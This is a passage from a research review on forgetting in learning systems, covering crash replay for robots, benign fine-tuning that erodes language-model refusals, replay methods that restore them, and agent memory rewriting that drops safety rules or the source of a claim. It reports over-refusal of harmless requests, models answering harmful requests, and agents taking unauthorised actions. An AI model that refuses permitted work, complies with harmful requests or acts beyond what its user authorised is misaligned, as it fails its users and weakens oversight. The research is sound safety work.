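Inflated estimates can make an agent too cautious, which can be unsafe for a robot that has to keep its balance. On flat ground, Ju and colleagues' network raised false alarms in about 7 per cent of safe episodes, compared with under 2 per cent for the older predictor. They consider this acceptable because the network missed fewer falls. But when they extended the network's prediction horizon from 25 steps to 50, it intervened so often that the robot earned less reward and, in some cases, succeeded less often.

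Replaying a few accidents very often also makes overfitting more likely, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its examples. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* warns that this is inevitable when sampling is directly proportional to error, which is one reason to keep α below 1. Separate buffers can make the problem worse. If the unsafe buffer holds five crashes and supplies 26 of the 32 examples in each batch, each crash will be replayed about five times per update, or 1.3 million times over 250,000 updates. If the robot was carrying red parcels in all five, the network may learn to treat red parcels as dangerous. More near misses would help because they add variety.

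A protected crash record can also remain after the danger is gone. Suppose somebody fits a non-slip surface to the ramp, and the robot then trains equally on old crashes and new safe trips. If nothing in its input shows that the surface has changed, its estimate will settle halfway between −100 and 1, at −49.5, and it will keep avoiding the ramp. Deleting old crashes would correct the estimate but restart the forgetting loop. Age doesn't show whether a hazard remains, because a year-old crash may involve a hazard that someone has since repaired or one that the robot has been avoiding. It would be safer to remove a crash only after someone had checked that the hazard was gone.

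Finally, someone has to define harm. Falls are easy to detect in a simulator, but Li and Okhrin had to predict collisions, estimate injuries, and decide how to balance average risk against fairness and the worst possible outcome. Gao and colleagues' simulated tasks supplied exact costs, but they acknowledge that real-world costs may be noisy. They suggest storing states with a high expected total cost, so that one bad reading matters less. This does not help if the system does not measure the harm at all. If a robot crushes a parcel without triggering a sensor, the system will record the step as safe and then train on it as an example of good driving.

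### Dangers the agent has never met

Waiting for an accident before learning from it is unacceptable when the accident could kill someone. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a model to generate the accidents instead. They start with recorded data that contains few or no safety violations, such as data from a robot that a person always stops just before it hits something. The last recorded states look safe, although the robot was already moving too fast to avoid a collision on its own.

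The PROCO system gives a language model a written description of the danger and asks it to write a function that flags unsafe states. If real examples are available (at most 100), the function should flag all of them. PROCO also checks what share of the safe data the function flags, and asks for a new version if that share is too high or too low. A separate model, trained on the recorded data, predicts what will happen after each action. PROCO uses it to simulate short runs from recorded states and keeps only the runs that contain a violation.

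Xue and colleagues deliberately make the flagging function too cautious, so that it also marks states near the real danger. This shortens the simulations, so fewer errors accumulate. If each simulated step is right 95 per cent of the time, three steps in a row are right 86 per cent of the time, and ten only 60 per cent. They report that adding PROCO to existing methods improved safety performance by more than 400 per cent on data containing only safe behaviour. Still, a model trained on safe data has the least evidence about what happens once things start to go wrong. Their strongest guarantee assumes that the true outcome is always among the model's predictions, which they admit is rarely true.

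An agent can also learn about dangers that others show it. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, gave an agent a few image sequences leading up to a fatal mistake, as a parent might warn a child. The agent received a penalty whenever what it saw resembled those sequences. It learned to avoid a fatal step that otherwise ended the run without a penalty. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced behaviour that Sanchez and colleagues compare to anxiety disorders. They assumed that the "parent" was completely reliable, so a mistaken warning would affect the agent as much as a correct one.

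Generated dangers still have to compete for replay. *ZenBrain* (2026), which follows Lee and Jung's model of the hippocampus, imagines alternative versions of failed episodes and then scores every candidate:

score = 0.4 × |prediction error| + 0.35 × reward + 0.25 × novelty

The system generates imagined failures, but its sampling rule favours successes. Reward is 0 for a failed episode and 1 for a complete success, so a failure needs a prediction error 0.875 higher to match an equally novel success. Novelty rises with the number of people and things linked to the episode, so an isolated accident also scores low on novelty.

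Simulation and demonstration also depend on somebody knowing what to warn about. A designer can easily describe a wet ramp, but if the robot crashed because of a loose wheel that nobody had thought of, the raw record of the crash might be the only way to discover the cause.

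## Replaying safety examples when language models are fine-tuned

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and other people then fine-tune those models for tasks such as answering medical questions or writing code. The new training data rarely includes harmful requests. If interleaving protects only the behaviors whose examples are mixed into training, fine-tuning should weaken the model's refusals even though nothing in the new data encourages harm.

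Researchers first showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety training. Yang and colleagues undid a model's safety training with about 100 deliberately harmful examples, and Qi and colleagues found that entirely harmless data could weaken it too. Many later experiments have reproduced the finding about harmless data, and researchers have recently been studying why it happens and how to prevent it.

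### Why harmless training weakens refusal

Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as one possible cause but did not test it. A model that stops refusing may no longer represent a request as harmful, or it may still represent the harm and answer anyway. Counting refusals cannot distinguish these cases. Cao, Lyu and colleagues distinguished them with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fitted the probes to eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions.

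In 84 of these versions, harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests that a model answers) rose by at least 10 percentage points. But at the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92 per cent of the harmful ones. Slightly later, at the last position before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38 per cent of the original separation, compared with 87 per cent in the others.

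The warehouse robot lost its lesson about the wet ramp in much the same way. Its wetness weight never changed, so a probe would have found that it still distinguished wet from dry even as it drove down. (A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues' probes also did less well on requests from unfamiliar sources.)

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 harmless examples, and its harmful compliance rose from 6 to 75 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell less, from 69 to 55. Harmful compliance still passed 50 per cent when they chose the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, so the damage did not depend on a few unlucky examples.

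Refusal also came back quickly. Ten safety examples were enough to return harmful compliance to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. This resembles the fast relearning that Hetherington and Seidenberg measured in much smaller networks. The loss of refusal is therefore ordinary forgetting, in that new training changed an old answer but left much of the knowledge behind it in place. The loss is unusual mainly in how quickly it happens.

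How much fine-tuning weakens refusal depends partly on the new data. Cao and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune seven models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. Refusal weakened in all 21 resulting versions. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not have this effect, although the maths problems raised one model's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. General instructions may do more damage because they look more like harmful requests, which also tend to ask the model to write or explain something. That would fit the sparrowhawk simulation, where the damage affected similar birds but not the trees.

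### Dark experience replay

If models stop refusing harmful requests because the fine-tuning data contains no refusals, adding some should help. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the first of two tasks and the customer's data as the second. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on maths problems, film review sentiment, or Python code, and compared six methods for preventing forgetting.

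Three of the methods store safety examples. Dark experience replay matches the model's old outputs on them, and refresh learning replays them with a step of deliberate unlearning before each update. A-GEM uses them only to remove the part of an update that would increase the error on them. Two others store no examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that were important for safety, and learning without forgetting keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to what it was before. The sixth method, MagMax, merges the weights learned in the two stages.

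| Harmful compliance after fine-tuning (%) | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |

All three methods that stored safety examples kept harmful compliance below 2 per cent. Dark experience replay had little effect on performance on the new tasks, lowering the maths score from 24.8 to 22.0 per cent, while refresh learning lowered the sentiment score by 8 points. Fine-tuning on maths damaged safety far more here than in most of Cao and colleagues' models. Alssum and colleagues had added the refusals to a base model themselves, and these may have been less firmly established than refusals from a developer's own safety training.

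Dark experience replay minimises

loss = average of CE(f(x), y) + λ × average of ‖f(x̃) − z‖²

The first average is over new examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y. CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how improbable the correct answer is under the model, and f gives the model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next word. This term teaches the new task. The second average is over stored safety requests x̃, and z holds the logits that the model produced for them before fine-tuning. This term preserves the model's old behaviour on those requests, including the relative probabilities it gave to different next words. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

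Suppose the model can begin its reply to a harmful request only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and originally scored them 4 and 1. Fine-tuning shifts the scores to 3 and 2. The model would still choose "Sorry", but the squared distance from the original scores is already (3 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2, so training pushes the scores back before the model stops refusing.

Learning without forgetting did nearly as well on harmless data without storing any safety examples, so replay is not the only way to protect refusal. But when Alssum and colleagues made 20 per cent of the maths training data harmful, harmful compliance rose to 56 per cent with learning without forgetting, compared with 3.5 per cent with dark experience replay. A method that only limits change on the new data has nothing to correct the model when those data contradict its earlier safety training.

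### Replayed examples or matched outputs?

An engineer could also replay the stored refusals as ordinary training examples. Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so each replay changes the model a little even if it has forgotten nothing. At the original scores of 4 and 1, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95, which leaves a loss of about 0.05, and replay raises that probability further. Replaying examples could therefore take a model past where it started, whereas matching the old outputs should return it there.

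Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the two parts separately and together. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. For each task, they mixed 5,000 new examples with the same 500 safety examples. Of the safety examples, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. In the table, over-refusal is the share of such harmless requests that the model refused on a deliberately difficult test. The results after fine-tuning are averages over three task orders.

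| | Mistral: harmful compliance (%) | Mistral: over-refusal (%) | Llama: harmful compliance (%) | Llama: over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Replayed examples | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matched outputs | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Either part prevents the loss of safety. Matching outputs left both models close to where they began. That was a good result for Llama's harmful compliance but a poor one for Mistral's, because Mistral had initially answered half of the harmful requests. Replaying examples nearly eliminated harmful compliance in both models, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. The examples did much more than prevent forgetting, because they taught Mistral to refuse requests it had previously answered.

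Llama already refused most of the difficult harmless requests, so its refusals on that test could not rise much. On XSTest, an over-refusal test, replayed examples raised its refusal rate from 4.8 to 24.9 per cent. The rate was 4.5 per cent with matched outputs and 10.5 per cent with the two combined. Scores on the three new tasks were similar under every method, so an engineer who checked only those scores would miss the added refusals.

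Without replay, Llama's final harmful compliance ranged from 20 to 52 per cent across the six task orders. Training on science questions raised harmful compliance to only 10 per cent when they came first, but it averaged 48 per cent when they came last. No order included safety examples, so their absence alone cannot explain how much safety a model loses. What the model has just learned must also affect how much damage the next task does. With both kinds of replay, harmful compliance ended below its starting level in all six orders on both models.

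### When the original examples are unavailable

These methods require suitable safety examples, but developers rarely publish the ones they used, and substitutes can make a model less safe. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) mixed a public dataset called BeaverTails into Llama-3-8B's fine-tuning data. The model's rate of harmful answers rose to 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent when they added no safety data.

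They instead have the model write its own examples. They prompt it for safety-related requests, collect its answers, and filter out repetitive or off-topic requests. A second model flags unsafe answers, which they replace with safe ones. They oversample these corrected cases, which make up less than a tenth of the collection, to fill up to half of the replayed examples. A random draw would mostly return requests that the model already handled well, a weakness that Barry and Love's generated images also had.

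When a tenth of the training mix came from this collection, the average rate of harmful answers over five tasks was 0.6 per cent for Llama and 13.7 per cent for Mistral, compared with 6.3 and 45.5 per cent after fine-tuning on the task alone. For OLMo2, whose original safety data are public, the generated examples did about as well as the originals (0.5 and 0.6 per cent). Accuracy on the new tasks mostly changed little, although Mistral lost 9 points on one.

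But on Llama, replaying the model's own answers without correcting them barely helped, leaving the rate at 5.9 per cent. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0 per cent, and correcting them lowered it to 0.6. Most of the benefit therefore came from teaching the model to refuse requests it had been answering unsafely. Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy, so their results do not show whether over-refusal rose as it did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models.

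### Choosing examples by gradient or surprise

Another approach filters the new data instead of replaying safety examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that examples with large gradients, which would change the weights most, did the most damage to safety. Many of these examples had very short answers, unlike a chat model's usual long ones. Their method trains on only the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median.

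Over four successive tasks, the method lowered average harmful compliance from 37 to 10 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44 to 18 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Training on a random fifth of the data gave 31 and 32 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the choice of examples. The method requires 51 per cent more computation. It slows the damage but does nothing to repair it, and Llama's 18 per cent is still high for a model that started at about 3 per cent.

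Surprise-driven replay favours the kind of example that this method discards. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, cite evidence that surprise guides replay in the brain, and store the old examples that a language model predicts worst. For a sequence of T words or word fragments, they define

surprise = −(1 / T) × Σ log p(each word, given the words before it)

Selecting stored examples by surprise, with an equal share of the buffer for each past task, gave an average final accuracy of 72.1 per cent on 15 text-classification tasks learned in succession, compared with 69.1 per cent for a buffer filled at random. Averaging the model's weights over time raised accuracy to 75.1 per cent. But part of the advantage over random selection came from the equal shares. In a comparison with 300 stored examples, where random selection also gave each task an equal share, selecting by surprise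 was only slightly more accurate, at 73.0 per cent compared with 72.3. Two earlier comparisons by other researchers had found that selecting by surprise worked poorly.

None of the 15 tasks involved safety, and selecting examples by surprise probably would not favour well-practised refusals. If a model gives each word of a stock refusal a probability of 0.95, the surprise per word is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05. For an ordinary passage whose words have a probability of 0.6, it is about 0.51, ten times as much. In a single buffer without quotas, almost any other example would be kept ahead of a refusal. The refusals' surprise would rise once fine-tuning had weakened them, but by then they might no longer be in the buffer. Hazard and colleagues also got much better results from scoring whole sequences than from scoring answers alone, so an example could be kept because its request was oddly worded, whether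 or not the request was dangerous.

Reserving a share of replay for safety examples would change this. Selecting by surprise within that share would favour refusals to which the model assigned low probability, including refusals of requests it was likely to answer. These are close to the corrected cases that accounted for most of the effect in Fang and colleagues' study. This method would also favour mislabelled examples, so somebody would have to check the selection.

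### How much replay is enough, and what it costs

Few safety examples are needed. Alssum and colleagues usually stored one for every 20 new examples. When they cut this to 50 safety examples for 5,000 new ones, a tenth of which were harmful, harmful compliance rose only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent. Fang and colleagues found that it was enough for safety examples to make up a tenth of the training mix, and that raising their share to three-tenths could make things worse. On one test after maths training, this increase raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 0.9 to 8.1 per cent. *DataRx* (2026) also found that adding more examples from one safety dataset sometimes increased harmful compliance, perhaps because the model overfitted to the narrow range of risks in that dataset.

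A small share of safety examples can work because most harmful requests are easy to tell apart from maths problems or film reviews, much as a working wetness sensor lets the robot tell wet ramps from dry ones. Harmless requests that look harmful are harder to tell from harmful ones, and the main drawback of replay is that the model can refuse more of them. *DataRx* found that improvements in safety generally came with more of this over-refusal.

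The models may contain some of the information they need to avoid this. Cao and colleagues' probes flagged 47 to 83 per cent of harmless requests written to look harmful when applied before the answer begins, but only 1 to 6 per cent when applied at the end of the request. However, the probes at the end of the request missed about half or more of the harmful requests from unfamiliar sources. Refusal seems to depend on how a request looks as well as what it asks for.

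The choice of replayed examples and the wording of their answers can reduce over-refusal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless requests in Mistral's buffer from 30 to 50 per cent, over-refusal on the difficult test fell by 11 to 15 points, but harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that harmless examples containing the features that set off refusals worked much better than general ones from Alpaca. In the sparrowhawk simulation, too, replay worked best when it concentrated on similar material. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fewer mistaken refusals when the answers in safety examples gave only the reasons for declining, without a statement of refusal, with both 256 and 2,048 examples.

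The interleaving account correctly predicts the main pattern, which is that refusal weakens when the fine-tuning data contains no refusal examples and persists when a modest number are included. It does not explain why task order matters so much or why replayed examples can also teach a model to refuse more than it ever did.

These experiments also test only whether models lose lessons they had already learned well. Alssum and colleagues' model had been trained on 5,000 harmful requests before fine-tuning began, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored only harmful requests that their models already refused. The health assistant that learned about chest pain from four conversations would have a much weaker grasp of its lesson. Matching its old outputs would preserve the lesson only as well as the assistant had learned it. Replaying the four conversations could strengthen the lesson, but the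 assistant might then memorise those patients' wording and fail to recognise the same pain when someone described it differently.

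## What is lost when agents rewrite their own notes

The health assistant could keep its four conversations about chest pain as text notes, which later training cannot overwrite. But notes pile up quickly, so many agents use a language model to merge, shorten and delete them between tasks. This rewriting can remove a lesson or leave it in a form that misleads the agent.

### How an agent consolidates its notes

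In May 2026 Anthropic launched "dreaming", a consolidation service for agents on its platform. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a scheduled process reads the records of past sessions and the existing notes, looks for patterns, and updates the notes. Customers can let it make changes automatically or review them first. Anthropic reports that completion rates for agents at Harvey, a legal-software company, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests.

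The patterns include recurring mistakes, workflows that several agents have converged on, and preferences shared across a team. All of these involve repetition. The announcement does not describe what happens to a mistake that one agent made only once.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, describe a similar process in enough detail to follow a single note through it. After each session, a language model writes new notes, each linked to the record of that session, without looking at the old ones. Every eight or ten sessions, a second model, the consolidator, collects the notes written since its last run and any older notes the agent has retrieved in that time. It can also search the other notes and open the linked records. It then writes replacements for the notes it collected:

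new store = (old store − collected notes) + replacement notes

Suppose the coding agent has just written its note about the clean-up script and the setting that wiped a customer database. The consolidator will collect this note on its next run, and the warning will be kept only if the consolidator includes it in the rewrite. The note then stays unchanged until the agent retrieves it, which queues it for rewriting again. The record of the original session remains, but the agent cannot search it while working.

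Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the agent's performance on a set of test tasks, plus how much the agent needed the notes. They estimated this need by removing some of the notes at random and measuring how far performance fell. Removing a duplicate doesn't lower performance, so the training discourages duplicates.

A rare warning can look just as unnecessary. Suppose the warning about the script matters in one task in 1,000, and the consolidator's notes are tested on 20 tasks. The chance that at least one of those tasks needs the warning is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent. Otherwise, removing the warning doesn't affect the test results either.

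With Auto-Dreamer, the agent succeeded in 41.1 per cent of tasks on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, compared with 34.1 per cent for the best alternative and 28.7 per cent without notes. Its notes took up a twelfth of the space of the best alternative's. Without further training, the same consolidator also led on the household tasks of ALFWorld (60.2 per cent against 58.4) and very narrowly on WebArena (52.3 against 52.0).

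Some of the improvement came from removing bad notes. In one case, the original notes named both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived animal. The consolidator replaced those notes with advice to compare the animals given as options.

But the trained version did worse than the untrained one on one type of task, examining an object under a lamp. In one example, an alarm clock was on one desk and the lamp was on another. The untrained version had kept such locations in its notes. The trained version had replaced them with general steps for examining an object, so the agent kept searching the wrong desk. Ye and colleagues call this loss of detail over-compression. The lost detail was specific to one situation, like the dangerous setting in the note about the script.

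Compaction, unlike consolidation, shortens the context of a task that is still running. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat both as choosing what to keep in a limited space. Many methods make this choice before anyone knows what the agent will need, and cannot recover what they discard. Agents also compact the same material repeatedly, but Colaco and Lahjouji found that researchers almost never measure the effect of that repetition.

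### Useful notes that get worse

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether consolidated notes stay useful as a model keeps rewriting them. They used experience that should have been helpful, such as correct solutions or problems the agent had already solved. The notes typically helped at first, then became less useful with further rewriting. On ScienceWorld, performance peaked after about 20 steps and declined until the test ended at 100, in some cases falling below the level without notes. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded 64 per cent of the time with notes drawn from eight examples, but only 20 per cent with notes drawn from 128, the same as with no notes.

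The clearest test used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without notes. It then wrote notes from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. When it consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 54 per cent within ten rounds. (The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent as the failure rate, but the results show that this was the accuracy and that about 46 per cent of the puzzles failed.)

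The one-pass notes came from the same solutions, so the damage must have come from the way the model updated its notes. But an agent at work gets its experience a little at a time and cannot wait to consolidate it all at once.

A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without notes. The model's average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without notes, 55.1 after one round of consolidation and 38.5 after ten, so most of the drop came from repeated consolidation.

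More capable models might manage their notes better. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their own notes, with the most reasoning each model supported.

| Accuracy on ARC-AGI puzzles (%) | No notes | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved and then declined. Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without notes. GPT-5.5, the strongest, gained the least from its notes and finished 10 points below where it started.

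Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting. The notes got worse even though the puzzles never changed, and old lessons became distorted, whereas a retrained network would have lost them. Replaying old examples protected refusals during fine-tuning, but it might not help much here, because the model was rereading the correct solutions throughout.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, they limited what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes.

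| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite notes | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the existing notes visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, with the existing notes hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw episodes and write no notes | 76.6 |

Banning rewriting while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by 20.8 points. When the model could only add notes, hiding the existing ones from it raised accuracy by 20 points, so mistakes in old notes were evidently spreading to new ones. Even with the best notes, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with raw episodes, probably because a model loses some information the first time it summarises an experience.

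In this test, the model did better when it could delete notes than when it could only add them. But the test used puzzles, where a bad note may mislead the model many times and a missing one leads to at most a few wrong answers. With safety warnings, a single missing note could do more harm than a bad one.

Agents that could choose whether to summarise seldom did so and mostly kept raw episodes. They were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise at every step, and agents that could not summarise did just as well as those that could choose. Raw records also worked better than notes outside the puzzles, on ALFWorld. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 54 per cent of tasks there without notes, 90 per cent with the full records of earlier tasks, and 58 to 85 per cent with notes from established consolidation methods. Summaries sometimes did better on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps,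 where Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74 per cent with the best set of notes and 70 per cent with the best selection of records.

### How a lesson loses its conditions

Zhang and colleagues traced the faulty notes to three causes. One was that the model merged experiences that did not belong together. When it managed its own store of ARC-AGI examples, the store covered all six puzzle types only after 71 steps and 568 examples. A model that had to summarise eight new examples at every step could not sort them first, and it often combined different types in one note.

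Another cause was narrow experience. When the examples all came from one family of puzzles, the notes came to describe those particular puzzles. The agent could still solve exact repeats, but it did badly on simple variations.

The third cause, and the most worrying for safety, was that rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. Some ALFWorld tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere, while others require it to clean the object first. Notes that lost this distinction misled the agent. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, overgeneral entries accumulated about five times as fast in notes consolidated across all the tasks up to that point as in notes written for each task separately.

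To be useful, the warning about the clean-up script has to include the condition that made the script dangerous. Without that condition, the warning could become too broad as well as too vague. "Never run clean-up scripts" would prevent another accident, but it would also stop the agent from doing harmless work, much as a fine-tuned model can learn to refuse too much.

When an agent rewrites its notes, it can also drop the limits on what it may do with them. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of a third party who reports that a user lives in Seattle. If the note says only "The user lives in Seattle", the agent may later update the user's profile, although the user never confirmed the address. Even if the claim is true, the note omits that nobody with the authority to approve the change has done so.

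The test used 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it directly, while in the other it came only from a source that could not authorise the action, such as a tool, an outside document or the assistant itself. Seven language models each consolidated these histories using seven sets of instructions based mostly on existing memory systems.

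In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had. The exception left out every unauthorised claim. On average, the models omitted 74 per cent of unauthorised claims, kept 8.2 per cent with their limits intact, and kept 17.8 per cent without them, so more than two-thirds of those that reached the notes had lost their limits.

The missing limits affected what agents did next. When notes included no information about their source, seven models carried out unauthorised actions about as often as authorised ones (50.3 and 49.4 per cent). Mentioning the source in the wording of the note reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5 per cent, while a separate label stating what the note could authorise reduced them to 5.8 per cent without reducing authorised actions.

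These labels also worked when they were assigned automatically. In a full test from conversation to action, a model identified the message behind each note, and the system labelled the note according to whether the user, the assistant or a tool had written that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero, while success on authorised tasks barely changed (39.7 and 40.0 per cent). Success was low with or without the labels, partly because the consolidator had left many necessary claims out of the notes, and labelling does not restore them.

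The same kind of error could turn a suggestion into a dangerous rule. If the coding agent reads a forum post that recommends skipping the backup before a clean-up, its notes might later contain the instruction "Skip the backup". Zhan and colleagues tested permissions rather than accidents, but their results suggest that an agent should store a lesson's source and limits separately from its wording, so that summarizing the notes cannot remove them.

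### Safety rules under repeated compaction

Rules that people write for an agent can disappear in much the same way during a single long task. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took 20 sets of agent instructions from public software projects and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to halve their length. They used the compaction command of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prompt telling the model to keep every safety rule word for word.

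After one round, 53 per cent of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10 per cent. Three other language models kept between 45 and 52 per cent in the first round, so the problem was not limited to Sonnet. If every round had removed the same share of rules as the first, about 4 per cent (0.53⁵) would have remained after five. Rules that survived one round were therefore somewhat more likely to survive later ones.

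The test may make the models look worse at preserving rules than they are. When a summary exceeded the length limit, the researchers shortened it before scoring, and some of the missing rules may have been in the part they cut. The limit in the fifth round is also unclear. If the text was halved each round, only about 3 per cent would remain after five rounds, which is probably too little to hold every rule.

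The proposed remedy, TypeCompact, sorts each line of the instructions into one of five types: safety rules, procedures, factual beliefs, preferences and past events. It keeps the rules and procedures word for word, shortens beliefs and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. It then checks that every rule is still present. If the rules do not fit, it reports that the result is unsafe.

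TypeCompact kept all the rules at half the original length, 95 per cent at a quarter and 80 per cent at a tenth. Over five rounds, it kept 96 per cent of the rules. Five halvings would leave only 3 per cent of the original length, and keeping that many rules in so little space would be hard, so the limit probably did not shrink that far. To do this, TypeCompact dropped about half of the beliefs and preferences in the first halving.

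These scores are high partly because the researchers used their classifier's labels to identify safety rules, and TypeCompact used such labels to choose what to keep. Two people who checked a sample judged that 86 per cent of TypeCompact's rules had survived, compared with an automatic score of 91 per cent. The simpler methods' scores fell much further under human judgement. One method that discarded the end of the text fell from 64 to 41 per cent, because people noticed missing qualifiers that the automatic test did not detect.

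Keeping safety rules therefore depends on recognising them. "Never prescribe penicillin to this patient" is easy to recognise as a rule, but "The patient is allergic to penicillin" is worded as a plain fact. About half of the safety sentences that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined in US drug labels were worded this way. An ordinary classifier based on a language model recognised such statements as rules only 62 per cent of the time, while SafetyMargin, a classifier that estimates whether removing a line would make some action unsafe, recognised 90 per cent of them.

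In 200 medical scenarios, TypeCompact with SafetyMargin preserved 95.5 per cent of the safety information, compared with 81 per cent for Sonnet. The items TypeCompact lost were ones its classifier had missed. But keeping only the beginning of the text preserved 93.5 per cent, which was not significantly worse.

A lesson from an accident is also harder to protect because it begins as a past event. "Refactored the login module yesterday" and "Wiped the customer database yesterday" have the same form, and TypeCompact protects past events least. SafetyMargin might identify the second as important, but Zerhoudi and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover consolidating episodes. Keeping rules word for word will not protect the lesson until somebody turns it into a rule.

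### Why agents can't just keep everything

Keeping every raw episode avoids the damage done by rewriting, but it works only for a while because the records grow without limit. Eventually the agent has to search them or leave some out. Zhang and colleagues got very good results with raw episodes, but accept that keeping them all cannot be the long-term solution.

Raw notes become harder to search long before they become too expensive to store. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks in which an agent learned the same lesson about reading results that span several pages, and wrote it down each time. When the agent later searched for the most relevant notes, copies of that lesson could take up all the available places. A warning recorded only once might then remain in storage but never be retrieved.

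Rewriting can also help an agent remember more within a limited space. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The notes were limited to 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth. The model correctly answered 76 per cent of questions about the conversations when it rewrote its notes every night, and 14 per cent when it kept only the most recent messages that fitted. On questions that required facts from several conversations, the scores were 71 per cent and zero.

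This is good evidence that rewriting is better than discarding everything but the latest messages, but Zou did not compare rewriting with keeping searchable records. The result may also be consistent with the decline Zhang and colleagues found, because ten nightly rewrites are far fewer than 400, and remembering a fact about a user is a different task from finding a general method for solving puzzles.

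The same experiment shows how a mistake can become established in the notes. Zou corrupted some of the day's messages before each rewrite. When the corruption was random text from *Moby-Dick*, the model usually recognised that it didn't belong and left it out. When 40 per cent of messages contained plausible wrong details, the model stored them as fact and its score fell to 60 per cent. On questions where some copies of the answer in the conversation were corrupted but at least one was intact, it answered 40 per cent correctly, compared with 75 per cent without corruption. A slightly wrong account of an accident could therefore displace an accurate one, and if the raw episode was no longer stored, the agent could not check its notes against it.

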